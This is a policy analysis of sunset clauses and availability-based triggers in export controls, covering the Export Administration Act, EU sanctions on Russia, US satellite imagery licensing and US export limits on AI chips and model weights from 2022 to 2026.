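Few in Congress wanted the controls to end, but members disagreed about how strict they should be. The House passed a new bill in 1996, and the Senate never voted on it. In 1999 a Senate committee approved another by 20 votes to 0, but several senators thought it would weaken security and it never reached a vote. The Senate passed a third by 85 to 14 on 6 September 2001. Two House committees amended a companion bill, the first in August 2001 and the second in March 2002, and it went no further. One obstacle was a provision to free mass-market goods from control, which some members feared would release sensitive technology. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) lists keeping the status quo as the first option for Congress.

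Because emergency powers would keep the controls in force even without a new law, exporters who wanted looser rules and members of Congress who wanted tighter ones could each hold out for a law they preferred. Had the controls really been about to end in August 2001, the two sides would probably have compromised.

In August 2018, after four decades of missed deadlines, Congress passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act. It repealed all but three sections of the 1979 Act (note in U.S. Code, 2020). The new Act has no expiry date, so the President's authority to control exports continues until Congress passes a law to end it.

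### The EU's sanctions on Russia

For eleven years EU governments had no comparable way around their own deadlines. The EU first imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Unless renewed, the main restrictions on trade, finance, energy and technology expire at the end of January and July, asset freezes on listed people and organisations in mid-March and mid-September, and measures on trade with Crimea on 23 June each year. All member governments, now 27, must agree to each renewal.

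EU governments renewed the trade and finance restrictions on Russia 22 times between June 2015 and December 2025 and never let them lapse. In March 2015 EU leaders had tied the sanctions to full implementation of the Minsk agreements, a ceasefire deal for eastern Ukraine, and for the first several years this was the test for renewal. Russia had clearly not met the condition, so officials usually prepared the renewal and ministers approved it without debate. In December 2015 Italy delayed the process by about a week because it wanted a political discussion first, but the renewal still went through before Christmas.

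Later demands concerned other things.

| Renewal | What Hungary wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Three Russian businessmen off the list | Nothing, and it dropped the demand |
| January 2025 | Help with gas supplies after Ukraine stopped the transit of Russian gas | A European Commission statement on energy security |
| March 2025 | Several names off the list | Four people removed, including Russia's sports minister |

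Hungary did not have to show in any of these cases that the danger from Russia had fallen. The expiry date let it trade its consent to renewal for concessions, which were usually modest. Removing four names was a small change when more than two thousand others stayed on the list. But the people removed in March 2025 came off because a government had asked for their removal at the right moment, which is hard to explain to those still listed.

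The six-month deadline also made it hard to plan further ahead. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on Russian central bank money frozen mostly in Europe. A single government's veto of a renewal would have released the money and stopped the repayments. The Commission proposed renewing the freeze every 36 months instead of every six, but Hungary refused.

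In December 2025 the other governments got around it by using an article of the EU treaties meant for serious economic difficulties, which requires only a qualified majority. They immobilised about €210 billion of central bank assets with no six-monthly renewal, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. The measure resembled the American emergency order, except that a large majority of governments had to vote for it.

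### What research on sunset clauses has found

The export law and the EU sanctions fit what researchers have found elsewhere. Governments usually renew measures that are due to expire, and an expiry date alone is not enough to bring about a real re-examination.

Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) surveyed the American states. Thirty-six had passed laws, mostly in the late 1970s, that would close public agencies unless the legislature renewed them. By the time of the survey, about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of staff time, and legislatures seldom closed an important agency.

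Counter-terrorism law is similar. The Patriot Act gave the US government new surveillance powers in 2001, and Congress set sixteen of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Emily Berman, a law professor, argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that such expiry dates had generally failed to make Congress seriously reassess the powers.

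In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using a provision of the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The provision was due to expire in June 2015, and its supporters could not get an unchanged renewal through the Senate. It lapsed for a day before Congress restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date would have achieved little without Snowden's disclosures, but it meant that critics only had to block a renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

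Trade law offers better evidence on reviews. The United States imposes antidumping duties, extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell unfairly cheaply. The duties end after five years unless the Commerce Department finds that dumping would probably resume and the International Trade Commission finds that it would probably harm American producers. In *Commerce Department Antidumping Sunset Reviews* (2002), the economist Michael Moore found that in the early reviews, Commerce almost always concluded that dumping would resume when domestic producers fought to keep a duty. Duties mostly ended because no producer had asked to keep them or because the Commission found no likely harm.

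That suggests a review is most useful when someone other than the rule's author does it. An expiry date is useful even without a review because it removes duties that nobody cares enough to defend. Entries on OFAC's sanctions list had no expiry date, and the list came to include dead people and defunct companies.

These studies are limited because researchers cannot compare the same law with and without an expiry date, and legislators tend to attach expiry dates to the laws they disagree about most. A high renewal rate may also mean that most of the rules were still worth having. The war explains the EU's record after 2022 better than inertia does.

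### Who has to gather the votes

An expiry date makes a restriction easier to end. A company or government that wants to end a restriction under an ordinary law has to build a majority for repeal, whereas a restriction with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters build a majority to renew it each time it is due to expire.

| Restriction | Who must act to keep it | What that required in practice |
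|---|---|---|
| Geospatial AI software | BIS, then after three years its Under Secretary | A proposal to Wassenaar and a published notice |
| Export Administration Act | Congress and the President | In most years after 1994, only the President's notice |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Every member government | Unanimous votes, sometimes after a concession |

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that expiring laws strengthen legislatures against the executive, because officials who want to keep their powers must return, explain how they have used them and accept new terms. The history of the export law from 1949 to 1979 supports this, but its later history shows that legislatures lose this advantage as soon as the executive has another source of authority. After 2001, presidents could continue the controls without Congress, which had little chance to attach conditions to them.

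A unanimity rule gives the most power to whichever participant least wants the decision. One US department can keep a company on the Entity List, and one EU government can threaten to end restrictions that the other 26 want. Neither process ties the outcome to the risk, and a restriction that expires unless everyone agrees to renew it could lapse while it is still needed.

Renewal also gives interest groups a regular date for lobbying. Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) makes this argument about American tax breaks that expire every year or two. Firms that benefit have to keep paying lobbyists to save the breaks, and legislators have reason to keep them temporary. An AI company facing a temporary restriction would have a similar reason to lobby at each renewal, but members of the public who benefit from the restriction probably would not.

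### When the risk is rising on the day

The main objection to a sunset is that it takes effect on a fixed date, whether or not the danger has passed. The Export Administration Act expired on 20 August 2001, three weeks before the attacks of 11 September. If Hungary had continued to oppose renewal in January 2025, the EU's trade restrictions on Russia would have ended during the war they were meant to shorten. A fixed waiting period between AI models, which some have proposed, would likewise end on schedule even if tests had just found something alarming. The usual answers to this objection reduce the problem but don't remove it.

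With staggered expiry dates, a failed vote ends only part of a restriction. If the EU had missed the January 2025 deadline, the asset freezes would have stood until March and the Crimea measures until June. But more dates also give member states more chances to bargain. Hungary made demands about gas in January and about the names on the sanctions list in March.

A required review before expiry gives the people voting some evidence, but it has to address the right question. In 2021 and 2022, BIS had to show that it had sent a proposal to Wassenaar, which is easy to verify but unrelated to what the software could do. If BIS had been required to publish an assessment of who else was selling such software and how armies were using it, the decision in January 2023 would at least have had a public reason.

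Short extensions give more time when the evidence is late or there are too few votes, and they work if someone uses that time. Congress extended the export law twice for short periods in 1993 and 1994 while it tried to write a new one, then let it lapse for six years. It later revived the law for ten months, but the law expired again two weeks before the Senate was due to debate the replacement. A limit on the number of extensions might have helped, but in 2012 BIS dropped its own three-year limit before it had ever used the category.

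Another, less discussed option is to let a restriction lapse into a weaker one. When the control on geospatial software ended, sellers could export to nearly every country without a licence, but they still needed one for buyers on the Entity List and for certain weapons-related uses. If an authority sets the expiry date too early, it loses the broad control but can still refuse licences for the highest-risk buyers. That is a much smaller mistake than losing all control, which makes it easier to set an early date.

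## Satellite images: limits tied to what others already sell

An automatic trigger makes a restriction depend on a fact instead of a date, often whether buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. The United States has used that test in its licences for private imaging satellites, in a special limit on images of Israel, and in general export law.

An American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate a satellite that can photograph the Earth or map it by radar. For years these licences carried permanent limits, for example on how fine a detail the company could record. By 2020 American radar satellites could not record anything finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold data at 0.24 metres. NOAA knew of about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and more than 250 others had since gone into operation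 or reached the planning stage.

In 2019 NOAA proposed sorting satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by their technical features. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk and that the criteria would soon be outdated. NOAA dropped the idea, and its *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) describes the final rule as a shift away from "a purely risk-based approach". Since July 2020 a licence has depended on who else supplies the same data.

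### The three tiers

| Tier | Who else supplies the same data | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, usually a foreign company | Basic conditions, mostly ones that Congress wrote into law |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Also obeying emergency orders to stop imaging or releasing data, and getting the owner's consent before photographing another satellite in detail |
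| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions and any temporary limits written for that system |

*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule in force in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines two sets of data as "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. Officials compare sharpness, wavelengths, how often the satellite passes over a place, and any restrictions that foreign governments impose, but they do not consider whether the two sets are equally dangerous. They judge what a satellite could do, even if its owner plans to do less.

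A system can move only towards lighter conditions, unless its owner asks to change the licence. An American system in Tier 2 can drop to Tier 1 if a foreign company begins to sell equivalent data, and it stays in Tier 1 even if that company later closes. Under the text of the rule, a system moves only when the Secretary of Commerce determines that it belongs in a lower tier, although NOAA described these moves as automatic. The Secretary has seven days to place a new application in a tier but no deadline for moving an existing system. Officials track the market, and NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) covers the second quarter of that year.

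### Temporary limits on new capabilities

When a satellite can do something that no other can, the government gets time to prepare for it:

1. Commerce notifies the Departments of Defense and State, which have 21 days to propose limits.
2. Commerce writes the least restrictive version it can. It has to consider whether the risk is specific and compelling and whether the government could protect itself another way, but it must accept Defense's or State's judgment on those points.
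3. A limit lasts at most one year, counted from when the government first has data good enough to evaluate the system.
4. Commerce can extend it twice, by up to a year each time, if Defense or State shows that the need continues. The company must have 60 days' notice.
5. After three years, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request a further extension, and neither may delegate the request.

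NOAA expected one year of limits to be enough in many cases, but the first set lasted three years, expiring on 19 July 2023. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*, NOAA removed 39 conditions from its Tier 3 licences, including all the temporary limits on X-band radar, a common type of imaging radar. For certain imaging modes, companies could now sell pictures of more than 99 per cent of the Earth's surface. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a small number of limits and must justify them again every year.

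A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping the rest of the limits. NOAA did not publish a detailed list of the limits it had removed, so outsiders cannot check how much danger they addressed.

The 2023 relaxation had more to do with the limits' expiry date than with foreign competition. The limits had applied to satellites that nobody else matched, and NOAA's administrator, Rick Spinrad, cited the three-year promise when he explained their removal. The expiry date probably worked because a cabinet member had to personally request any renewal. By contrast, BIS needed only two routine notices to keep its control on geospatial AI software in place for its full three years.

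The tiers were still in use in July 2026, according to SatNews (2026). The *Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill that reached the Senate in March 2025, would change NOAA's yearly reports to Congress. SatNews expects it to make the agency publish its reasons for placing systems in tiers. The expiry dates cover only the custom limits on Tier 3 systems, so they would not end a blackout like the one described in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), in which a satellite company popular with journalists withheld images of the Middle East indefinitely during the war with Iran.

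### Eight years late over Israel

In June 1996 the Israeli newspaper Yediot Aharonot printed an American spy satellite photograph of the Dimona nuclear reactor on its front page. President Clinton had recently declassified hundreds of thousands of such pictures. The next day Senator Jon Kyl introduced what became the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which allows a US licence for images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those "available from commercial sources". In practice "commercial sources" meant foreign ones, and regulators applied the limit to the Palestinian territories too.

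The law doesn't specify a resolution, so officials had to choose one. They first thought 1 metre would be acceptable, because Russia was selling film images at about that resolution. In July 1998 they decided that nobody could reliably buy 1-metre images and settled on 2 metres, which remained the limit for 22 years.

Airbus launched the first of its two Pléiades satellites in December 2011 and sold images of Israel at 0.5 metres from 2012. Spanish, Anglo-Chinese and South Korean satellites followed. Zerbini and Fradley showed in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* that the Pléiades images covered all of both territories. American companies had to blur their images and fell behind Airbus in this market (Michigan Public, 2023).

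NOAA had promised in 2006 to review the foreign market at least once a year and publish the results. Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, archaeologists at Oxford, found no published results before 2017, only a brief mention in 2007 of a review that had changed nothing. They suggest this was because NOAA was short of money and staff, and because American satellite companies stood to gain little from raising the matter and risked annoying the administration. NOAA did eventually cut the limit for the rest of the world from 0.5 to 0.25 metres when one of those companies, DigitalGlobe, wanted it loosened. They also suggest that dealers had come to believe sharp images of Israel were forbidden. One American dealer refused to sell the archaeologists Pléiades images finer than 2 metres, then offered them sharper Korean ones.

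The two archaeologists wanted to look for looting pits at ancient sites in the West Bank, which don't show up at 2-metre resolution. Fradley (2020) recalls in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* that they spent two weeks in March 2017 collecting evidence of foreign sales and wrote to NOAA. NOAA took more than a year to review the matter and ruled against them. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018), it accepted that foreign satellites were taking finer pictures, but found that operators sold very few of them, made customers apply, and often barred buyers from passing the images on. NOAA did not publish its method, so outsiders could not see why it had discounted images that the archaeologists had been able to buy.

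Campaigners kept raising the matter at meetings of NOAA's advisory committee, and NOAA agreed to look at it again. Sarah Brothers, a NOAA official, reported in *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (2020) that 12 companies in 8 foreign countries operated satellites with a resolution finer than 2 metres. She had contacted 16 sellers, of which five sold such images of Israel, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. Analysts then measured 12 sample images and found that their resolution differed from the advertised figure by less than 6 centimetres on average.

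The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* changed the limit to 0.4 metres in July 2020. The legal test was the same as in 2018, and full foreign coverage had existed before either review. The market had grown a little, but the bigger difference seems to be that in 2020 an official was willing to test the archaeologists' evidence. Neither the law nor the regulations specify how many sellers make an image "available", so whether five out of sixteen is enough is also a matter of judgment.

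Commerce has promised to review the new figure routinely and has invited the public to send evidence, but it has set no dates. In 2023, after NOAA's other changes, Israel was the only place with a limit on sharpness, according to Joe Morrison of the radar company Umbra. Morrison told Payload that Umbra applies the limit to a whole image if any part of it shows Israel.

### Foreign availability findings in export law

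General export law has a more formal version of the same idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation* describes how an exporter can ask the bureau to remove a national-security control by proving that foreigners already supply the item. The exporter must show that the foreign item is of comparable quality, comes from outside US jurisdiction, is actually available to the country in question, and exists in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. For a country such as China, the quantity must be enough to meet its military needs.

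BIS has five months to decide once it opens an assessment on an exporter's claim. If one of its technical advisory committees certifies that the item is available, BIS has 90 days. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a request, with no deadline. A positive finding can lead to the control's removal, or only to talks with the Wassenaar Arrangement about dropping it.

The office lists one assessment, which BIS began in September 2014. SEMI, the trade association of chip-equipment makers, had claimed that Chinese firms were making plasma dry etching machines, which cut the fine patterns on chips. BIS agreed in February 2015 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015), and the US government prepared a proposal to Wassenaar to remove the control. In May 2015 BIS also made the machines eligible for an exception that let civilian buyers in China and some other countries get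 them without a licence.

Exporters rarely use the procedure, partly because evidence of a Chinese competitor's output and quality is hard to collect. A successful claim also benefits every American competitor, which may be why a trade association brought this one. Goods that another member of an export control group sells under licence ordinarily don't count, which excludes much of what Japanese and European companies make. Companies also have easier options, such as the informal requests that got computer makers a higher limit in 2002.

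### What a trigger needs

All three arrangements depend on someone making a finding, and they differ in how hard they push that person to act.

| | Satellite tiers | Images of Israel | Foreign availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to establish | Others sell a market substitute | Foreign sellers offer sharper images | Comparable foreign goods exist in sufficient quantity |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | BIS, for the Secretary |
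| Deadline | Seven days for a new application, none for moving an existing system | None | Five months on an exporter's claim |
| If nobody acts | The tier stays, but temporary limits expire | The limit stays | The control stays |

The limit on Israel lagged by eight years, even though the sharpness of a satellite image is about as measurable as anything in this field. Besides tying a limit to a measurable fact, the law has to name the person who must make the finding and set a deadline, preferably with a consequence for missing it. NOAA could have missed every yearly review after 2006 without any change to a licence. If the limit had instead moved automatically to the sharpest image that a licensee could prove it had bought abroad, unless Commerce disproved the claim within 60 days, it would probably have changed soon after 2012.

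The person named also needs staff. Brothers headed the licensing office by early 2025, lost that job in the government's mass dismissal of probationary employees, and then got it back, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Satellite companies worried that the cuts would delay new licences and changes to existing ones.

### When a restriction fails but the danger remains

Wide availability shows that a restriction no longer keeps something from the people it was meant to stop, not that those people have become harmless. NOAA acknowledged this in 2020, explaining that Tier 1 systems get the lightest conditions because Commerce "cannot prevent the harm" they might cause when foreigners sell the same data. Just before the limit changed, Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020) reported that Israeli officials feared the two groups would use sharper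 commercial images to plan rocket strikes. Nobody in Washington had found that fear mistaken when the limit changed.

Lifting a control that has failed can still be right. Keeping it loses American companies sales, and the limit on satellite images also kept information from archaeologists and aid groups, while anyone with the money could buy from Airbus. But a control rarely fails completely. In 2018 NOAA cited two obstacles, an application form and a ban on sharing, which matter little to a university but a good deal to a militia that can't give its real name. Those obstacles disappear when sharp images appear on a free map. A test of market substitutes will miss this because it considers ordinary customers, while the danger comes from an unusual one. The same difficulty arises with AI model weights, where a 2025 US rule tied its limit to the best model anyone could download.

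If the danger remains after a limit is lifted, someone has to deal with it in another way. The 2020 rule therefore moved more of the work of protecting national security from satellite companies to the government, and its temporary limits gave the government up to three years to adapt. But the rule does not require anyone to show that the government has adapted. NOAA argued that foreign competitors would probably be developing the same capability by then, and that keeping the limits would only encourage them. It suspected that strict American rules had already driven some operators abroad. If so, the restrictions had helped to create the foreign supply that justified lifting them.

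The rule that satellites can move only to a less restricted tier is harder to defend. If the US frees an American satellite only because foreign sellers offer the same images, that reason disappears when they stop. A US limit would then work again, and the danger would still exist, but the satellite would stay in Tier 1. The rule does have a good commercial justification, because companies need to know that their licences won't tighten without warning.

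## AI chips and model weights: US export limits since 2022

NOAA had to compare American satellites with foreign ones, but BIS sets the performance limit for AI chips itself. Since October 2022, US officials have changed that limit, applied it to more countries and allowed exports of chips above it on special terms. In January 2025, BIS did tie one limit to what outsiders could already get. It covered the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. BIS abandoned that limit before any company had to comply.

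### Measuring a chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first limited AI chip exports to China in October 2022 because it had found that the chips could help China modernise its military, design weapons of mass destruction and run mass surveillance, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporting a chip to China required a licence if both its processing speed and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips met set thresholds.

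The measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × L

A chip's score is 2 × M × L, where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers involved. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, scores about 15,800.

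The second condition was the weak point because it covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second. Nvidia made versions of both chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

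In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density:

PD = TPP / A

Density is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a designer could make a chip small enough to score under 4,800 and sell four in place of one. A chip that scores 4,700 with an area of 700 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it needs a licence even though its score is below 4,800.

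| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper band | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper band | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower band | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower band | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Sellers could ship lower-band chips to China after notifying BIS, which might then require a licence application. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both bands. Neither formula counts how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a great deal for running a model but little for training one. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100.

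BIS rewrote its chip export rule in 2023 because Nvidia had lawfully designed a useful chip that the original formula did not cover. Neither China's intentions nor BIS's account of the danger had changed since 2022. The H20 suggests that the second formula had the same problem.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The earlier limits applied to China and other countries that Washington distrusted. In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended them to the whole world. BIS reasoned that the most advanced models could help non-experts make weapons or support cyberattacks, and that thieves could steal them even from a friendly country. It cited assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security, so this rule rested on more published analysis than any other step described here.

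For chips, the rule divided the world into three groups. Companies in eighteen allied places, such as Japan and Norway, could buy nearly freely if they certified that they met certain requirements. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, stayed under the existing restrictions. Every other country had a fixed allocation for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with more for data centres that passed security checks.

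The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with 10^26 FLOPs or more. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and the allied places. BIS added no restrictions on foreigners using the models over the internet.

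Models with freely published weights were exempt, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. BIS judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The largest well-documented open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained with about 4×10^25 FLOPs, so the exemption did not yet free any model above the control threshold.

BIS then also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 4×10^26 FLOPs, and officials judged power by training compute, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 FLOPs would have become exempt that day, without a petition or a finding about foreign supply. This trigger is almost fully automatic. The reasoning behind it is sound but incomplete, since controlling a closed model's weights protects little if a spy can download a better model.

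The trigger has two serious problems, though. The first is that it measures compute rather than ability. A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek published R1, which came close to the best closed models on many reasoning tests. Its base model had taken only about 3×10^24 FLOPs to train, so R1 would not have set off a trigger based on compute. A trigger based on ability would have responded, but someone would have to choose and run the tests, so the trigger would no longer be automatic.

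The other problem is that any publisher could loosen the limit, including one that had done no safety testing and presumably one in China. A reckless release could raise the limit, which would be unlikely to come back down because nobody can recall published weights. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, ignores what other AI models already make available. I think California's rule is better suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous, while the Diffusion Rule's is better suited to deciding whether guarding a model is worth the trouble.

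### Withdrawn before it applied

The deadline for both complying with the AI Diffusion Rule and commenting on it was 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Neither reason concerns the theft of model weights or the diversion of chips. They may still have been good reasons, since a country ranked below others, such as Norway, might well buy Chinese chips instead.

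BIS issued guidance in its place, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law and that selling computing power to train Chinese models for military use carried risks. It also listed signs that a buyer might pass chips on, and promised a replacement rule.

Morrison Foerster notes that the formal repeal of 19 November 2026 removed the category for model weights. Its adjustable threshold therefore never changed, and closed American weights now have no specific export control. The same rule also tightened the limits on chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

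BIS's interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing reversed its earlier position. In 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, and anyone may comment until 19 January 2027.

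### The H20: stopped, then sold for a share

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for export to China, as did any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. According to Nvidia's disclosure, the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS published no analysis and asked for no comments. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments.

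Three months later the administration reversed itself, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, though nobody claimed that the supercomputer risk cited in April had gone away. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two explanations in the same week. He said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also said that the sales were part of a trade deal in which China would release rare-earth magnets.

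The government still did not issue the licences until August, when Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids charging for licence applications. By the end of August the government had published no regulation to put it into effect.

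Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter ending in October, a very small amount for the company.

### The H200: a stronger chip for a larger share

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take a 25 per cent cut. The H200's total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* notes that on the same day prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s.

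The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP threshold is more than four times the old upper limit. It is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900, so BIS evidently decided which chips to cover before it set the number.

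An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- the sale will not take up factory capacity needed for American orders;
- shipments to China will stay at or below half of the number sold in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own remote customers;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment.

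The first three conditions protect American supply. Only customer screening and the existing bans on military buyers directly address misuse, and BIS has little means of checking the screening inside China. The testing condition also lets the government charge a 25 per cent tariff, because most of these chips are made in Taiwan and become imports when they pass through an American laboratory. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces the presumption of refusal, though it would be no more dangerous than one tested in the United States.

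BIS said that relaxing license review for H200 exports to China and Macau would secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, said in its press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the President spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The rule's explanation does not estimate what Chinese chipmakers could supply or what Chinese buyers might do with the H200. BIS issued it as a final rule with no comment period, under the export law's exemption from the usual procedure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

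*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that chip exports had been "minimal". In August, China let the first deliveries reach ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. Most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

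On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) shows that this was the company's choice. Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with the President, returned as chief executive six days later, so the halt may not last. Any seller can still use the January policy.

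| Date | Step | Reason officials gave | Assessment of risk published | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips | Chinese weapons and surveillance | Findings in the rule | Comments after it took effect |
| October 2023 | New formula, more countries | Chips designed to slip past the limits | Reasoning in the rule | Comments after publication |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Theft and diversion | Reasoning in the rule, citing other agencies | Comments before companies had to comply |
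| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Use in Chinese supercomputers | None | None |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Innovation and diplomacy | None | None |
| July–August 2025 | H20 allowed, for 15 per cent | Old chip, dependence on US technology, magnets | None | None |
| January 2026 | H200 considered case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff | US leadership, jobs | None | None |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, five more countries | Chinese firms renting chips abroad | Diversion risks cited in the rule | Comments until January 2027 |

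BIS invited comments on every rule that tightened the limits as a whole, usually after issuing the rule, but on none of the steps that loosened them.

### What Congress has proposed

Since 1997, a President who wants to raise the limit on supercomputer exports has had to justify the change to Congress. No such requirement covers AI chips, but two bills from December 2025 would create a similar one.

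The SAFE Chips Act, from Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, would freeze the limits for 30 months. After that, the Commerce Department would have to brief Congress a month before loosening them. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in the House by Brian Mast, borrows from the law on arms sales by giving Congress notice of a proposed chip sale to China and 30 days to pass a resolution blocking it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

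Briefing Congress a month in advance would probably have changed little over the H200, since the President announced the policy five weeks before the rule took effect. A blocking resolution is formally stronger, but the President can veto it, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the White House wants. The supercomputer record isn't encouraging either, since Congress never blocked an increase in the export threshold.

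Other bills address supply and smuggling. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill and negotiators removed it, but the supply conditions in the January rule resemble it. After Huang's return, members of both parties pressed for the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop legally exported chips from being redirected to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026) reported that three proposals for tighter limits were under discussion in late November.

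### Did Chinese chips change the balance?

The administration's defenders say that the limits had stopped working. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's TPP, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking several hundred of them into one system. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that White House officials had compared such a system with Nvidia's best and concluded that Huawei could make a few million chips in 2026. Six months earlier, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 in 2025. If the later estimate was right, a ban on the H200 mainly drove customers to Huawei.

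China's behaviour seems to fit. In January 2026, David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). According to James, domestically made chips held the Chinese market by August.

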